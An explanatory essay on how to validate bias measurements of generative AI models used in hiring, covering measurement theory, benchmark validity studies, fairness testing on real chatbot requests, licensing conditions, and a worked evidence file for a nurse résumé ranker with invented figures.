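Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem. They separate four things that testers often treat as one. Suppose a developer wants to measure how often its model produces text that demeans social groups. The developer starts with a background concept, which includes everything people might mean by demeaning text. It then chooses an explicit definition, such as text that compares a group to an animal or a disease. It uses instruments, such as written guidelines and the people who apply them, to count these passages, and the counts are the measurements.

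If developers define bias separately from the tests that measure it, people without technical training can challenge the definition. A disabled reader might object that the definition doesn't include calling disabled people "inspirational". In hiring, a developer might define bias as any change in score when only the applicant's name changes. A nurse with a career gap could point out, before anyone runs a test, that this definition would miss the penalty she faces for that gap.

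Wallach and colleagues then list seven kinds of evidence about a measurement, most of which would be familiar to a personnel psychologist. Testers should ask whether the measurement looks reasonable, covers the concept, agrees with other measures of the same concept, and differs from measures of other concepts. They should also ask whether it fits what people already know, whether it predicts outcomes outside the test, and what consequences its use has.

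*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also argues for starting with the claim. It criticizes the use of narrow test results to support broad claims, such as that a model can reason in general. *Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI's summary of this work for policymakers, starts by identifying the exact claim. A high score on mathematical olympiad problems is evidence of skill at those problems, but reasoning like a human expert also takes common sense and adaptability.

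A developer can test a narrow claim such as "Changing Daniel to Emma moves nursing applicants' scores by less than one point on average, under these 30 instructions," but "our model is unbiased" is far too broad to test. A vendor can also see what the narrow claim leaves out.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, show how much a test's label can differ from what it measures. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and compared the resulting rankings. The gender and race versions of one benchmark agreed much more closely than two different benchmarks of gender bias did, although benchmarks that measure the same bias should rank models similarly. The average correlations differed by 0.72.

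The popular benchmark BBQ asks questions like Anthropic's about who was forgetful at a book club. When the text doesn't give the answer, a biased model may guess from a stereotype, but a model that reasons badly may make the same guess. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

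Desai and colleagues caution that bias may have several unrelated parts, in which case two good tests of it could disagree. General ability may also raise a model's scores on many benchmarks. Either way, a developer can't treat a better BBQ score as evidence of fairer hiring, because the model may just have become better at reasoning.

Few test-makers do this kind of checking. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

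| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Among the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% used one that experts dispute. Fewer than 10% of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers all kinds of benchmarks, not just those for bias, and excludes companies' private tests. Two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. Even on a generous reading, common practice falls far short of the standards the Uniform Guidelines set for employers.

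Bean and colleagues recommend that test-makers define what they measure, exclude unrelated skills, sample tasks representatively and explain any reuse of old data. They also recommend checking whether models have already seen the questions, reporting uncertainty, analysing errors and justifying the test's relevance.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds that people can find some faults only by inspecting each question and its results. If a developer published every test résumé, instruction and score, a vendor could discover, for instance, that none of the nurses' résumés included work in intensive care. However, later models may learn from the published résumés. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret for this reason, so a developer could publish most of its résumés and hold back the rest.

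All this takes time and expertise. To people who said they had no time or budget to consult social scientists, Wallach and colleagues replied that doing so is optional but probably wise when the stakes are high. They also admit that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough. General-purpose models pose a bigger difficulty because testers must examine validity again in every new context. Testers can use the method to make each claim honest, but it does not help a developer choose which of thousands of possible uses to examine.

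### Testing a sample of uses

A developer can't test every use of a model, but it could test a sample of uses and report the results for each. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for such reports, in which a tester measures the amount of a concept in a population of instances. In hiring, the amount might be an average change in score, the concept might be the effect of an applicant's name, and the population might be all nursing résumés that vendors score with the model. Of these parts, developers most often leave the population vague.

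One way to define the population is to look at what people already use a model for. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to sort about 11.4 million real ChatGPT requests into 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as employment and travel. They then varied the user's name and had another model check each pair of replies for harmful stereotypes, as OpenAI later did in its test of GPT-5.6.

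Replies vary by chance, so Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the share of reply pairs that reversed the stereotype from the share that fit it. One user asked for 5 project ideas in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model suggests education projects to 60% of women and 40% of men, and engineering projects to everyone else. The replies to a random woman and man will fit the stereotype 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and reverse it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the net rate is 20%. In the actual test, the difference between names disappeared when "5" was changed to "some" in the request.

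In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for the newer models. Separating the results by task revealed that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate above 2% when it wrote stories, though the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The judging model's ratings correlated well with people's ratings on gender (0.86) but poorly on stereotypes of Hispanic users (0.34), so the results on race are less certain.

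This is much better evidence about ordinary conversation than invented questions would be, but it has three gaps as a guide to hiring. Only 30% of the requests fitted any of the 66 tasks. The requests came from ChatGPT subscribers, so they would not include résumés that a vendor's software sends directly to the model. And, as with GPT-5.6, the test varied the name of the person using the model, not the applicant's.

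Sampling by frequency also gives little weight to rare uses with serious consequences. Suppose one request in 10,000 is to score a job applicant. A random sample of 100,000 requests would include about ten of these. If the model penalized women by five points in those requests and treated everyone alike in the rest, the average gap would be 0.0005 points.

A developer could avoid this by first listing decisions that matter, as Anthropic's researchers did with their 70 kinds of decision, and then sampling real instructions for each. For hiring, it might choose 50 occupations and 30 vendors' instructions, and score 200 résumés under two names for every combination:

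50 × 30 × 200 × 2 = 600,000 scores

Even at one cent each, the scores would cost $6,000, which is trivial for a company that trains such models. The number of instructions matters more than the number of résumés. If one instruction in ten produces a large gap, a random sample of ten instructions has a 35% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 30 has only a 4% chance.

The developer should then report results by occupation, instruction and cutoff, including the worst results. The cutoff matters because the same gap in scores lowers the impact ratio more when an employer is more selective.

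The main objection is that the sample would soon be out of date, or unrepresentative from the start. Vendors may not want to share their instructions, and nobody can sample uses that people have yet to invent. Developers that release a model for others to run on their own computers can't observe its use. A sample of uses therefore supports claims only about the kinds of use it includes. Disclosure by vendors would improve the sample considerably.

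### Conditions on release

A developer could also release a model for most purposes while barring risky uses it hasn't tested. Eloundou and colleagues note that OpenAI's usage policies in 2024 prohibited high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety, rights or well-being. A less drastic option would be a licence, which could permit résumé ranking only by vendors that name the job, keep their instruction and model version fixed, and submit paired-prompt results.

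Raman and colleagues would decide which uses need such conditions by considering how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how widely companies use it, and which groups bear the burden. They reject the computing power used in training as a test of fairness risk, because even a simple statistical formula can discriminate. Hiring raises concern on at least the first two criteria, since a rejected applicant misses out on a job and usually can't choose how an employer screens people.

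Conditions of use are harder to enforce than to write. OpenAI sorted millions of requests by task, so a developer that runs its own model could probably recognise many requests to score résumés. The developer would find it harder to tell whether a recruiter then read the résumés or just followed the scores. A ban on automated decisions may therefore change little if recruiters approve whatever the model recommends. Raman and colleagues cite studies in which human oversight often failed to prevent bias.

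Conditions also have drawbacks for applicants. If a developer bars the use of its model in hiring, employers may turn to a competitor's untested model or to unstructured interviews, which predict performance poorly. A licence avoids some of this, but it requires the developer to judge its own customers, and small vendors may struggle to pay for the tests. A licence seems most useful where the tests are inexpensive and the possible harm is serious, as with the effect of names on résumé scores.

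### Leaving validation to the employer

The simplest proposal is to require nothing of the developer and let each employer validate the tools it uses. US law already puts most of the burden on employers. The employer knows the job, sets the cutoff and sees how people perform, so its evidence is about the actual hiring decision. Raman and colleagues want providers to share some duties, but they agree that fairness emerges from how people use a model and is not a fixed property of it.

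Early testing can also do harm if employers trust it too much. Zollo and colleagues warn of "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking), in which a company finds, deliberately or not, a test that its system passes even though the system discriminates in use. A hospital that saw a developer's certificate of fairness might not check its own results unless it had to do its own study.

This argument is strong against certificates but weak against early tests, because some faults are very hard for a single employer to detect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the hospital, and 10% of the men and 40% of the women have a career gap. Their scores would otherwise follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10, but the model deducts five points from everyone with a gap. The hospital interviews the top 20.

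The employer would expect to interview 10 men and 10 women without the penalty, and about 11 men and 9 women with it. Nobody could detect that difference from one round of hiring, or even several. A developer that added a career gap to 200 résumés would easily find the penalty. If the effect varied between résumés with a standard deviation of four points, the developer's estimate of the average effect would be accurate to within about half a point, with 95% confidence.

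If every employer had to find the penalty alone, most would miss it, and those that found it couldn't change the model. Leaving all the testing to employers therefore loses the evidence that is easiest to collect early. Employers should still make the final judgment, since no earlier test can establish whether a career gap matters to nursing at that hospital.

### A worked file for the résumé ranker

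Test publishers usually provide a manual that explains what a test is for, how to score it and what evidence supports it. The developer, vendor and hospital could keep a similar file for the résumé ranker, each adding what it can find out. The example entries below use invented figures. The last column shows whether the evidence and methods described so far would support relying on each entry.

| Who | Entry | Supported? |
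|---|---|---|
| Developer | Exact model version and settings, available until December 2028 | Yes. Scores can change with either |
| Developer | Changing Daniel to Emma moves nursing scores by 0.2 points on average, and by more than 1 point under 2 of 30 instructions | Yes, for similar instructions |
| Developer | A two-year career gap lowers scores by 5 points on average, and by 2 to 8 depending on the instruction | Yes, for similar instructions |
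| Developer | Rewording a résumé typically moves its score by 2 points | Yes, as a warning against fine rankings |
| Developer | The model answers 96% of general questions about stereotypes correctly | No, as evidence about hiring |
| Vendor | Ward nurses at 12 hospitals do essentially the same work | Yes, if the job analysis is sound |
| Vendor | With the final instruction and a hospital's details, a career gap lowers scores by 1 point | Yes, for this version |
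| Vendor | Among 300 nurses, scores correlate 0.25 with accuracy in giving medication (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35) | Partly. The method is well established, but there is little research of this kind on general-purpose models |
| Hospital | Its nurses' duties match the vendor's job analysis | Yes. Only the hospital can confirm this |
| Hospital | In a trial on last year's 200 applications, the top 20 are 11 men and 9 women, an impact ratio of 0.82 (95% interval 0.35 to 1.89) | Partly. This is the right measure, but the numbers are small |
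| Hospital | Recruiters interview 17 of the 20 highest scorers and 3 other applicants | Yes. It shows how much the scores matter |
| Hospital | Nurses hired despite lower scores perform as well as the others | Not yet. Too few have been at work long enough |

The developer can finish its five entries before release, but it has no basis for a sixth declaring the model fair for hiring. Its finding about career gaps is still the most useful in the file, because the vendor learns from it what to look for. The vendor tries different instructions and finds that asking the model to count a nurse's total ward experience reduces the penalty from five points to one.

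The hospital can't confirm this improvement from its trial. The expected impact ratio would be about 0.95 with a one-point penalty and about 0.80 with the full five points. The trial's ratio of 0.82 is compatible with both, so the hospital has to rely on the vendor's paired-prompt test for this fault.

The trial is still worth running. It uses real applicants and the hospital's own cutoff, and it affects nobody, because the hospital has already filled last year's jobs. A large disparity would show up even in 200 applications. The hospital could then ask for changes before new applicants compete, when an employer has more room to act under the Supreme Court's reasoning in Ricci.

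The vendor must also check that the new instruction selects good nurses. This doesn't require another long study, because the vendor already has the 300 nurses' original résumés and medication records. It scores the résumés under both the old and new instructions and compares how strongly each set of scores correlates with the medication records. If the correlations are 0.24 and 0.25, the study shows no detectable loss of accuracy from the smaller penalty. If the vendor tries 60 instructions and keeps the best, it should confirm the result with nurses from hospitals outside the study, since the best result may be partly due to luck.

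The vendor can use the same records when the developer withdraws the model in December 2028. The job analysis will still be valid, but the vendor needs to rerun the paired-prompt tests on the replacement and rescore the 300 résumés. This takes days instead of the years the original study needed, but it requires permission to keep the nurses' data. A weakness will remain if the hospitals hired those nurses partly on the old model's scores, because the sample will then include few people whom only the new model would have chosen.
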